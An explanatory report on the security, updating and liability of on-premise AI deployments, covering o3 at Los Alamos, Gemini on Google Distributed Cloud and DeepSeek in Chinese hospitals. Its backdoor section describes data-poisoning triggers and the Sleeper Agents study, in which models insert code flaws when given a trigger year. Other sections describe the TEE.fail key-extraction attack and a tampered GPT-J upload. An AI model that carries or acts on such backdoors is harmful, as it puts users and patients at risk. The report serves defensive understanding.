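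OpenAI promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and said its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Such a review can stop a bad project from starting, but is a poor way to catch a user who later asks the model for something outside the approved project. OpenAI's usual monitoring does not work on a machine with no outside connection, so the company can learn what people type only if the laboratories show its cleared staff the logs. The public accounts do not cover whether the laboratories do this.

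Thirteen months later, OpenAI told the Department of War that it would supply models only through the cloud, where it could run its own classifiers. At Los Alamos it had accepted much less control, as far as outsiders can tell. One reason may be that the customer was a single guarded site with a few thousand specialists. Another may be that OpenAI had assessed the model, o3, as below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities, above which its rules require stronger security.

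### Gemini in the customer's data centre

In April 2025, Google said it would offer Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a product that puts servers running Google's cloud software in a customer's building. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described this as the first closed frontier model that customers could run on-premise, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic did not support this for their latest models. The briefcases reached Los Alamos the next month, but as a special arrangement for one customer.

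On 27 August 2025, Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud and offered a preview on the connected version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

The connected version runs on hardware that Google has certified, and the customer's prompts stay on its own network, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. However, it needs a constant internet connection so that Google can keep checking that the servers run approved software. This makes it unsuitable for a ministry that needs the system to keep working if a cable is cut or a dispute with Google arises. Google probably also receives some operating data, since Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) list as a known fault that certain measurements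 failed to reach Cloud Monitoring, Google's service for tracking performance.

The air-gapped version has no link to Google. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, staff download the platform's software on a computer with internet access, copy it to a portable drive, carry the drive to the isolated site and check that the files arrived unaltered. Google cannot see the prompts or push an update, but the customer still depends on Google's releases for new models and repairs. One update, described in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes*, added billing codes the platform needed to offer Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fixed a fault that could lose a disk-encryption passphrase during an upgrade, leaving a server unable to restart until someone rebuilt it by hand.

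TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026) reports that since April 2026 customers have also been able to get Gemini through Cirrascale, a cloud company that runs it in its own data centres, either connected or air-gapped. "Air-gapped" is used loosely here. In *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, Cirrascale's Dave Driggers says the server has to connect back to Google to load a new model, though it can use a private line. A customer that can never allow such a connection needs another way to get new versions.

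| | o3 on Venado | Gemini, connected version | Gemini, air-gapped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | OpenAI, and Los Alamos on its own machine | Google, with a protected copy on the customer's servers | Google, with a copy on the customer's or a partner's servers |
| How do new versions arrive? | By hand, at least the first time | From Google, presumably over the connection | On a portable drive, or over a brief private connection for Cirrascale's server |
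| How often? | No public schedule found | No public schedule found | No public schedule found |
| What can the vendor see? | Planned uses, and whatever the laboratories choose to show | Proof of which software is running, and probably performance data | Whatever the customer reports |

### What a thief would gain

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of all the computing and research that went into training, and can run the model without the vendor's classifiers and monitoring. The vendor cannot recall or patch the stolen copy. The thief can also use the weights to search automatically for new jailbreaks, which may work against the vendor's hosted copy.

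Stealing a model is a limited shortcut. The thief needs servers that can run it, which for a large model means at least a rack of expensive GPUs or a cloud company that does little to vet its customers. A stolen model also becomes outdated as quickly as any other. Stealing the contents of those briefcases would have been far more valuable in May 2025 than now, because open-weight models have since overtaken o3. A thief today would mostly learn how OpenAI built its models.

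### Five levels of security

The usual scale for judging protection against theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. They identified 38 ways of attacking weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw, and proposed five security levels, each of which should stop a stronger kind of attacker.

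| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, days of work, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agencies on ordinary operations | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
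| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. One of its most urgent recommendations was to gather all copies of the weights onto a small number of closely watched systems, but delivering models to customers spreads copies across more systems.

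AI companies have since adopted rules that tighten as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic introduced its third-tier security standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard has more than 100 controls, including a second person's approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. Copying a one-terabyte file takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but a limit of 10 megabits a second makes it take more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic designed the standard to stop most criminal groups, but not states or sophisticated insiders. Under the standard, Anthropic also had to document how the weights would stay protected on a partner's systems.

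Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. Its 2025 safety framework recommends at least level 2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty weapons, and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework has its own scale. OpenAI began treating new models as "High" in biology in July 2025, two months after it sent o3 to Los Alamos, so a newer model would have to meet stricter security rules before OpenAI could send it there.

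The companies set these policies themselves, and outsiders can check little of how well they work. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It cited RAND's view of level 5 as an example of a standard that a single company could not reach.

### Confidential computing

A vendor can put weights on a customer's servers without letting the customer read them by using confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's data encrypted in memory and shields it from the machine's owner. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes it as protecting both weights and prompts. Products differ in the details, but the sequence is roughly this:

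1. The vendor encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer. The vendor keeps the key.
2. The customer's server starts a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off computer within the computer. The processor encrypts its memory, so even an administrator with full control of the server sees only scrambled data. A GPU with the same feature extends the protection to the chip that runs the model.
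3. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
4. The processor signs that fingerprint with a secret key tied to the physical chip. It includes a random number that the vendor's key service has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old answer.
5. The key service checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
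6. If both match, the service sends the key for the weights in a form that only this virtual machine can open. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The fourth and fifth steps are called remote attestation. If an administrator altered the serving software to copy the weights to a disk, the fingerprint would change and the machine would not receive the key. This also stops the customer from retraining the model or removing its refusals, which some customers will see as a drawback. Google's connected version repeats the attestation over the internet. At an isolated site, the check has to happen either while the vendor loads the model or through a local key service that the vendor supplies.

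Attestation identifies the software but does not make it free of bugs. If an approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the weights can leak even though the program passed every check. The scheme also depends on the chip maker, whose signing keys authenticate every machine.

The most serious limit is physical access. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the security company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, using parts that cost less than $1,000. The memory encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, so they could use the repeats to work out the chip's secret signing key. With that key, an attacker can forge an attestation and have the key that decrypts the model's weights sent to an unprotected machine. The attack worked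 on current Intel and AMD processors, and the researchers also used it to defeat Nvidia's protection for GPUs. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind.

A cloud company can argue that nobody can physically tamper with its servers. With an on-premise model, the threat may be the customer's own technician, who has both the server and the administrator's password. *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* states that possession of the hardware does not give access to the model, but the TEE.fail attack is a good reason to doubt that as a general rule. The attack takes skill, and there is no public sign that anyone has used it to steal Gemini. Locked cabinets, cameras and tamper seals still matter, even with encrypted memory.

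### Whether extra copies raise the risk

Each delivery of a model adds a place where its weights could be stolen and a group of people with access to them. Armed guards cannot rule out theft by insiders, who walk past them every day. In 2006, police searching a trailer in a drug investigation found classified Los Alamos documents that a contract worker had carried out on paper and on a thumb drive. Today's pocket drives can hold the weights of many large models.

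Isolated government networks may also be weaker inside than their reputation suggests. The Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that the model had broken into almost all of them, "not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency, and the agency declined to comment. The result is stronger evidence about an intruder who is already inside than about one on the internet, because the testers' starting point is not public and an attacker would still need physical access to a network with no outside link.

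One argument for delivering a model to a customer's own machines is that it can be harder to hack there. A hosted model runs in many data centres, on machines that accept requests from millions of strangers and that large engineering teams change every day. A sealed copy at a weapons laboratory has a fence, vetted staff and no internet connection, so a remote hacker, the most common kind, would have to recruit someone with access to the site.

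Both arguments can be right, depending on the numbers. If a thief has a chance q of stealing the model from its vendor in a given year and a chance p at each of n customer sites, and thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose q is 2% and p is 0.5%, so theft is a quarter as likely at each site as at the vendor. One site raises the total risk from 2% to 2.5%, and ten sites raise it to 6.8%. If the vendor's risk is 20%, ten sites raise the total only to 23.9%. An extra copy never lowers the risk of theft, but one well-guarded copy adds little, especially when the vendor's risk is high.

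On that reasoning, the Los Alamos delivery was a modest risk. A product sold to many organisations is harder to defend, because not all of them will guard a server room as closely as a nuclear laboratory does. Their sites also run the same software and certified hardware, so one flaw could expose every copy. Confidential computing makes theft harder at each site but does not remove that shared weakness.

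### Tampering and signatures

Users of an open-weight model need to know that their copy is the one the developer released, though they don't have to worry about theft. To demonstrate the risk, in July 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open model, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, leaving its other answers almost unchanged. It uploaded the altered model to the public library Hugging Face under a name one letter different from the real developer's. The altered model scored nearly the same as the original on a standard test. A hospital could miss a similar edit to a drug dose for months.

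A checksum can reveal an alteration of this kind if the user has the correct one to compare with. A hash function computes the checksum by turning a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Google's instructions for its air-gapped product allow either of two hash functions, SHA-256 or MD5. SHA-256 is the better choice because researchers have known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. Neither is much use if the attacker can change both the file and the page that shows its checksum.

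Digital signatures deal with that weakness. The developer lists the model's files with their hashes and signs the list with a private key. The hospital recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it got through a separate channel. An attacker can replace the files but cannot sign the new list without the private key. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a tool that does this for AI models. The hospital also has to check who signed, since an impostor with a similar name can validly sign its own files. It should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, in case somebody has altered the stored copy. It still needs patches for the serving software, which a signature on the weights does not cover.

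### A backdoor in the genuine file

Signatures don't protect against problems introduced before the developer signed the model. Developers train models on large amounts of text from the internet, where an attacker can publish pages that teach a model a backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents added to the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger, the word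 SUDO in angle brackets, and then gibberish. With 100 documents the backdoor did not form reliably. With 250, models of every size produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behaved normally, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The study's largest model was small by current standards, and producing nonsense is a simpler behaviour than quietly recommending the wrong drug. The researchers did not show that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler behaviour like that, or that a backdoor planted this way would survive the later training a commercial model goes through. Such training does not reliably remove backdoors, though. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the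 prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

A checksum cannot detect a backdoor of this kind because it only shows whether two files match. The developer trains the model on the poisoned pages, which puts the backdoor in the weights, and then computes the checksum from those weights. Every genuine copy therefore contains the backdoor and matches the published checksum. A match proves that the hospital received what the developer released, but the developer may not know about the backdoor.

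Testing before use will miss most triggers, so the best defence is for the developer to filter training data and record where it came from. Few developers publish their data, even when they publish the weights, so a hospital usually cannot check that this was done. It can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do on its own, for example by letting it draft a prescription but not send one.

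## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

Los Alamos needed a special agreement with OpenAI to hold a copy of o3, but anyone can download an open-weight model. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the weights of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. The licence lets anyone use and modify R1 commercially for free. On 10 February the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University announced that it had installed DeepSeek, the earliest hospital deployment that Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*.

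Other hospitals followed quickly. Caixin Global's *DeepSeek Integration Gives China's Health Care Stocks Shot in the Arm* (2025) reported that over 100 top-tier public hospitals had tried DeepSeek by early March. The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* reported that at least 300 hospitals of all grades were using it. By mid-May, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2025) were surveying pilot hospitals nationwide, as described in *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China*. The largest of these counts, more than 830 hospitals by June, comes from *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (Wang and Zhou, 2025). It includes 445 tertiary (top-grade) hospitals, about one in nine nationwide. These totals come mostly from hospitals' own announcements, so they count installations and are weak evidence of how many doctors use the model.

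### Why hospitals moved so fast

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so hospitals there chose between a Chinese model in a Chinese company's cloud and a model on their own machines. Free model weights made the second option much cheaper.

Hospitals usually ran DeepSeek locally to protect patient data. *DeepSeek reshaping healthcare in China's tertiary hospitals* (2025), an early overview, states that all the hospitals using DeepSeek processed medical data inside their internal networks. This was close to true, but Jiang and colleagues later found one hospital that also used a cloud version and many that did not disclose where their model ran. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the preference for local use partly to policy requirements and partly to the difficulty of removing identifying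 details from records before sending them out. For example, a note that mentions "the headmaster of the village school" can identify a patient without giving a name.

The state encouraged this adoption but did not order it. In November 2024 the National Health Commission and two other agencies published a guide to 84 uses of AI in health care, and the government's 2025 work report promised support for large models. Local governments installed DeepSeek too, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Wang and Zhou found no policy document to support a widely read article's claim that every tertiary hospital had to adopt AI by the end of 2025.

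Prestige probably explains much of how quickly hospitals adopted DeepSeek. Jiang and colleagues argue that social media pressured them to adopt it quickly or look backward. Hospitals under that pressure have a reason to announce successes and keep quiet about problems, so their announcements, which are the main evidence of what they did, may leave problems out.

### What the top 100 hospitals disclosed

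Jiang and colleagues searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of the top 100 hospitals in a 2023 ranking, first in May 2025 and again on 28 June. One researcher coded each announcement for the model's version, purpose, tests and risks, and a second checked all the coding. The two disagreed on 23 of 348 decisions and settled those by discussion.

They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. Of these, 37 deployments in 33 hospitals dated from the first month, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 37 hospitals. The percentages below are shares of the 58 deployments.

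| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments | Share of 58 |
|---|---|---|
| That the model ran on private servers | 37 | 64% |
| Which DeepSeek model it was (always R1) | 26 | 45% |
| That it had assessed the model before use | 21 | 36% |
| Results of that assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Possible risks | 5 | 9% |
| Test data and methods | 0 | 0% |

More than 36% of hospitals may have done some testing, since a hospital can test a model without publishing the results. But few could have tested R1 thoroughly in the first month, because it came out just before the Lunar New Year holiday and the first hospitals had about three weeks to install it, connect it to their records and try it out. Jiang and colleagues think that most hospitals went ahead without a comprehensive assessment, and that smaller hospitals may have done worse.

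Testing mattered because many hospitals wanted DeepSeek to help with medical decisions as well as paperwork. They listed diagnosis as a purpose in 35 of the 58 deployments and treatment or medication advice in 23. Hospitals that gave accuracy figures reported 90% to 100% for diagnosis and 85% to 95% for treatment advice. Published studies that compared DeepSeek's diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89% accuracy. The figures come from different tests, so the gap does not prove that hospitals exaggerated, but nobody can check the hospitals' figures without their test cases.

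Jiang and colleagues found 27 published studies, most of which used invented cases, and the median study had only 21 cases. A model that answers all 21 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 13%, since a model with that error rate has a 5% chance of getting 21 right in a row (0.87²¹ ≈ 0.05). None of the studies tested a model as a hospital had installed it. Still, 13 of the 27 warned of inappropriate recommendations, a risk that only one hospital disclosure mentioned.

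### One name for several models

Many hospitals that announced "DeepSeek" had installed something much smaller than R1. The full model has 671 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights. DeepSeek also published smaller versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, in three steps:

1. DeepSeek took open-weight models that other companies had already trained. The 32-billion-parameter version started as Alibaba's Qwen, and the 70-billion version as Meta's Llama.
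2. It used R1 to produce about 800,000 worked examples, most of them with the reasoning written out.
3. It trained each small model to predict R1's text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. The training reduces the sum −Σ ln q(yₜ), where q(yₜ) is the probability that the small model gave to the word R1 wrote at position t.

A hospital that runs "DeepSeek 70B" is running a Llama model retrained on R1's answers. For example, R1 might write that a patient with very high potassium needs an urgent ECG. If the smaller model gives "ECG" a probability of 10%, its training penalty for that word is 2.3. If training raises the probability to 60%, the penalty falls to 0.5. Over many examples, the smaller model picks up R1's way of working through a problem. It still has far less capacity to store medical knowledge than R1, and it keeps many of the gaps and habits of the original Llama.

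Lv and colleagues collected announcements from China's top 20 hospitals, and from ten others that adopted R1 early, between 20 January and 20 March 2025. Six of the top 20 named a specific size, as did all ten of the others. The paper's main text gives different totals for the ten, but its hospital-by-hospital list supports these:

| Version | Estimated cost per year | Top-20 hospitals | Ten other hospitals |
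|---|---|---|---|
| 671B (full R1) | 2 million yuan or more (about $280,000) | 5, one of which also ran the 70B version | 2 |
| 70B (distilled) | 400,000 to 1 million yuan | 0 | 3 |
| 32B (distilled) | 100,000 to 300,000 yuan | 1 | 4 |
| Both 70B and 32B | not estimated | 0 | 1 |

The cost estimates for the full model are probably too low. The size of a model's weights in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 4 bits per parameter, a 32B model needs 16 gigabytes, which fits on one high-end gaming card. R1 at its original 8 bits needs about 671 gigabytes. Lv and colleagues list 160 gigabytes of GPU memory for it, which would leave fewer than 2 bits per parameter. Compressing a model that far can damage its answers, so two hospitals with the "full" R1 may not have equally good models.

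Hospitals can't safely apply one version's test results to another. According to Wang and Zhou, R1 came first among nine models in a Stanford evaluation of clinical tasks, winning 66% of its comparisons. That result is weak evidence of how well a retrained Qwen model with a twentieth of R1's parameters would perform. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that distillation can also weaken a model's safeguards. Since 32 of the 58 disclosures in the top-100 review named no model, outsiders often cannot tell which published tests apply.

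Lv and colleagues think the 32B version is good enough for routine work such as checking records, and that 90% of routine medical tasks consist of processing text. Two of the eight authors work for Digital Health China, which built a DeepSeek-based model with one of the top 20 hospitals, so the company has an interest in hospitals adopting these systems. Lv and colleagues still call DeepSeek a risky choice for smaller regional hospitals and suggest that these hospitals may do better to wait for more mature products.

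### Time savings, announced and measured

Hospitals have announced large time savings. Liao, Chen and Li (2025) quote a breast surgeon in Xiamen who used to spend 10 to 30 minutes on a routine progress note and now spends about five, including checking. Fujian Daily (2025) reports that another hospital in the province cut the time for a discharge record from an average of 45 minutes to about eight. At a hospital in Zhejiang, a DeepSeek-based assistant nearly doubled doctors' efficiency, according to Huanqiu's *AI辅助医疗诊断 这个“D医生”靠谱吗?*. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a letter to a medical journal, cites a 40-fold gain in efficiency for patient follow-ups, but its abstract gives no method.

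These are estimates by the hospitals and their doctors. The savings are plausible because language models are best at drafting text, but the time for a note depends on how carefully the doctor checks it. A doctor who only skims the draft saves the most time and is the most likely to miss an omitted allergy. A hospital could measure the benefit by randomly assigning patients to have their notes written with or without the model, timing the work on each note, and having other doctors check both sets for errors. No Chinese hospital appears to have published such a trial of its own DeepSeek installation.

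The best evidence on use comes from *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions across China. About 43% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, with a higher share in the east (48%) than in the centre (29%) or west (23%). But only 112 respondents, about 20%, had ever used it to write clinical documents. Even if all 112 worked at institutions that had deployed it, they would be only about 45% of the roughly 247 respondents at such institutions.

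The researchers recruited through professional networks and online platforms, which probably attracted people already interested in AI, so actual use may have been lower than the survey found. Some respondents may also have used DeepSeek for other tasks, such as looking up treatments. Low use limits the harm a badly tested model can do, but it also means the time savings hospitals announce are an unreliable guide to what the average doctor saves.

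### Security work moves to the hospital

In 2025 a group of researchers including Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". According to The Star, they argued that installing the model locally "shifts security responsibilities to individual healthcare facilities", many of which lack the systems to defend themselves. They were also concerned that some doctors might trust plausible but false answers, while more careful ones would have to check the model's output under time pressure.

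The hospital's own IT department has to patch the servers, watch for intruders and control who can log in, alongside maintaining its other systems. At Huashan Hospital in Shanghai, one of the country's best, a manager quoted by China Innovation Watch counted 186 core systems on the internal network alone. The more of these a hospital connects to the model, the more records an intruder could reach through it. *DeepSeek在医院应用中的变革与思考* (He and Guo, 2026), written by staff at a hospital in Suqian, lists data security and technical resources among the main problems.

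Keeping the model on an internal network shuts out strangers on the internet, but not a careless employee, an infected laptop or a contractor with a password. Hospitals often need contractors to set up a model even when it runs locally. The Zhejiang hospital's assistant, WiNEX Copilot, for example, is a commercial product. A hospital that depends on a contractor for repairs may have to wait for that smaller company just as it would for a vendor.

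Local deployment also had benefits that a hosted service could not easily match. Hospitals could adapt the model. Liuzhou People's Hospital, for example, used DeepSeek to build a cell-recognition system, which was still in testing in early 2025. Hospitals could also keep using the version they had tested, and no outsider could switch it off.

For a top hospital with engineers and money, these advantages plausibly outweigh the extra security work. The case for running a model locally is much weaker for lower-grade hospitals such as Rongxian Second People's Hospital, which Lv and colleagues list as running the 70B version locally. They recommend that small hospitals and community clinics use a cloud service, which somebody else maintains, provided it meets the rules on patient data.

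### Did anyone update R1?

DeepSeek has released several better models since January 2025. DeepSeek's *更新日志* (2026), its update log, records that R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, hallucinated much less than the first version. This was also a safety fix, because a hallucinated test result in a patient's record can lead to the wrong treatment. Hospitals with the full model could install it easily, since a private installation needed only the new weights and one changed configuration file, according to ModelScope, a Chinese library of open models.

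Hospitals with the distilled versions had a harder choice, because DeepSeek distilled R1-0528 into an 8-billion-parameter model but released no new 32B or 70B versions. A hospital with the 32B model could move to a much smaller DeepSeek model, buy far more hardware to run the full model, switch to another developer's model or keep the model it had.

Later releases have raised the hardware requirements. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, V3.2 in December, a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the final V4-Pro on 13 August. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 2.4 times as many as R1. Even at 4 bits each, its weights take 800 gigabytes, so a server with just enough memory for R1 cannot hold them. DeepSeek also offers a smaller model, V4-Flash.

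There seems to be no published evidence on whether hospitals moved to any of these releases, who made the decision or whether they tested again. In the studies of early adoption, Lv and colleagues stopped collecting data two months before R1-0528 came out, and Jiang and colleagues stopped one month after. Most disclosures did not give a version, and the rest listed "R1" without distinguishing the January model from its successor. Only two of the 48 hospitals mentioned updating data or further training among their measures to reduce risk. Liu and colleagues' 2026 survey covered deployment, use and attitudes.

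Some hospitals have probably updated, since leading ones have their own AI teams and a reason to announce new models. In December 2026, a hospital that has not updated would be running a model that is nearly two years old and lacks the reduction in hallucinations DeepSeek made in May 2025.

Customers of DeepSeek's hosted service had the opposite problem, because their model changed without any action on their part. Their applications called an alias, deepseek-reasoner, which DeepSeek switched to R1-0528, then V3.1, then three later versions by December 2025. These updates brought the hallucination fix along with every other change. DeepSeek gave three months' notice that it would retire the alias in July 2026. Hospitals with local copies avoided the automatic changes and the retirement, but they had to notice each release and decide what to do about it.

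Hospitals have since begun to build and share their own models, which makes some of them vendors. China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reports that East Hospital in Shanghai has developed Med-Go, a medical model now used at 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals. If those sites run separate copies, East Hospital's developers have to get each fix to more than 76 places. West China Hospital in Chengdu says that documentation software built on its own model wrote 1.1 million records in 2025 and, by the hospital's estimate, saved doctors over 300,000 hours, or about 16 minutes per record.

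### Who is liable for a wrong answer

Wang and Zhou, legal scholars in Hunan, examined who would have to compensate a patient harmed by advice from a locally installed DeepSeek. China's Civil Code offers two main routes. Under product liability, a patient can claim for harm from a defective product without proving anyone was careless. Under liability for diagnosis and treatment, the patient has to show that the hospital or its staff were at fault. Wang and Zhou expect the second route to apply in most cases, so the hospital would pay rather than DeepSeek.

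They reason that DeepSeek supplies information and advice, while the doctor decides. The developer also tells users that its medical answers are for reference only. A court would ask whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have in the same circumstances. A doctor who accepts an obviously wrong suggestion could be at fault, and so could one who ignores good advice from the model and sticks to an outdated treatment. A doctor who rejects the advice for reasons that respected colleagues would support should not be at fault, even if the advice turns out to be right.

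Wang and Zhou argue that the hospital itself must compensate a patient who is harmed because it failed to train staff or to update and maintain the system in time. If a hospital kept the January 2025 version of R1 and a hallucination harmed a patient, the patient's lawyer could point out that DeepSeek had published a fix. If the hospital installed the fix without testing it and a new error caused the harm, the lawyer could blame the lack of testing. A hospital can best protect itself by recording when it learned of each release, what it tested, and why it did or did not switch.

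The route could change if regulators treated the system as a medical device. Under 2021 guidance from the National Medical Products Administration, software can count as a device when it processes data from medical devices, such as CT images, for a medical purpose, but generally not when it handles only text, such as patients' complaints and report conclusions. A DeepSeek tool that summarises notes would probably fall outside the definition, but one that uses the same model to recommend treatment from scans could need registration in Class III, the strictest category, if its safety and effectiveness are not yet well established.

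Wang and Zhou searched China's public database of judgments and found no malpractice dispute over AI software as of late 2025. They did find convincing hoaxes, including a detailed report of a fictitious 3-million-yuan lawsuit at a Beijing court in March 2025.

Few rules apply specifically to hospitals that run such models. In February 2025 Hunan's medical insurance bureau notified pharmacies that it was banning AI from automatically generating prescriptions, in line with a 2022 national rule for online medical care. Shanghai's plan for medical AI requires physicians to verify the diagnoses that AI suggests. In March 2025 two groups of experts in law and ethics published a nonbinding consensus recommending that hospitals assess their clinical needs, their data and infrastructure, and the legal and ethical risks before deploying DeepSeek.

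Jiang and colleagues see a gap in China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The rules place duties on companies that provide AI services but do little to control how hospitals test and use the models. Jiang and colleagues recommend requiring hospitals to publish how they tested a model and having those reports independently checked. Hospitals could also be required to publish a new test report whenever they change the model version.

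The technology is also spreading to places with fewer staff. Xinhua's *AI drives digital transformation in China's primary care* (2026) describes a national push to put AI assistants in community health centres, where they write records, screen for medication risks and remind patients about follow-up. One centre in Beijing uses AI to monitor people with chronic diseases and forward high-risk cases to their family doctors. On Wang and Zhou's reading of the law, a small centre running such a system would have the same duty to train its staff and maintain the software as a hospital with its own AI department.

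## Small isolated deployments in hospitals and a UK ministry

Most of the Chinese hospitals that installed DeepSeek published little about how they set it up or tested it. University Hospital Bonn in Germany also ran the full DeepSeek-R1, and released its prompts, deployment software and trial results. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes a server that processes patient records without removing names and has no internet access. Twenty-two radiologists used it for a week in July 2025.

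### A server designed for a break-in

The Bonn team assumed that an attacker might already be running code inside the system. The server depends on open-source programs, ready-made software packages and a model file from outside the hospital, and any of these could contain something malicious. The design tries to stop an intruder from sending patient data out. It has four parts:

1. Network segments. Each program runs in a container, a closed-off space on the server with its own network connections. Staff enter through a zone that accepts connections only from the hospital's network. The chat page and the model sit in an internal zone with no route out. An optional third zone lets through narrow exceptions, such as checking a login against the hospital's staff directory.
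2. Firewall rules on the host. The host is the server's main operating system, which carries all traffic to and from the containers. It blocks everything except connections to exact addresses inside the hospital. A malicious program in a container cannot change these rules unless it first breaks out of the container.
3. Isolation tests. Automated tests try to reach public internet addresses from inside the containers, and pass only if every attempt fails. The team can rerun them after an update to check that nothing has opened by accident.
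4. Continuous monitoring. While the system runs, a monitor checks whether a forbidden connection has become possible. If one has, it shuts the containers down.

Suppose someone hides code in a model file. When the serving software loads the file, the code runs and tries to copy prompts to a computer abroad. The internal zone has no route to that computer. If an administrator had mistakenly connected the zone to the wrong network, the firewall would still block the traffic. If the firewall rule were also missing, the monitor should detect the opening and stop the service. The radiologists would lose their assistant, and only data sent in the moments before the shutdown could escape.

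The staff directory is a possible way out of the isolated system, so the team put a proxy in front of it that contacts one fixed address and checks that server's certificate. The host is the other weak point, because an attacker who broke out of a container and took over the host could rewrite the firewall. The team removed container privileges that would make such an attack easier. The system passed all its automated tests, and the monitor detected no breach during the trial. These results show that the controls worked as configured, but the 22 users were friendly and would not have tried unusual ways around them.

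Isolation does not affect the quality of the answers. A backdoor that altered a drug dose would work as well on this server as on any other.

### What 22 radiologists reported

Seventeen of the radiologists were residents, still in specialist training. The server's eight A100 GPUs have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, less than R1 needs at its original precision, so the team compressed the model. The radiologists could use ten ready-made prompts whenever they wanted. Afterwards they rated each prompt they had used on a scale of 0 to 10 and said whether they had seen a critical error, which the team defined as a hallucination, omission or false statement that could harm a patient if uncorrected.

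| Task | Users | Median quality rating | Users who saw a critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or improve a report | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Draft a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |
| Correct grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Apply a radiology guideline | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Suggest diagnosis codes | 9 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Write a follow-up report | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Simplify a report for the patient | 7 | 8.0 | 0 |
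| Restructure a CT report | 5 | 8.0 | 1 |
| Draft an email | 5 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Translate | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |

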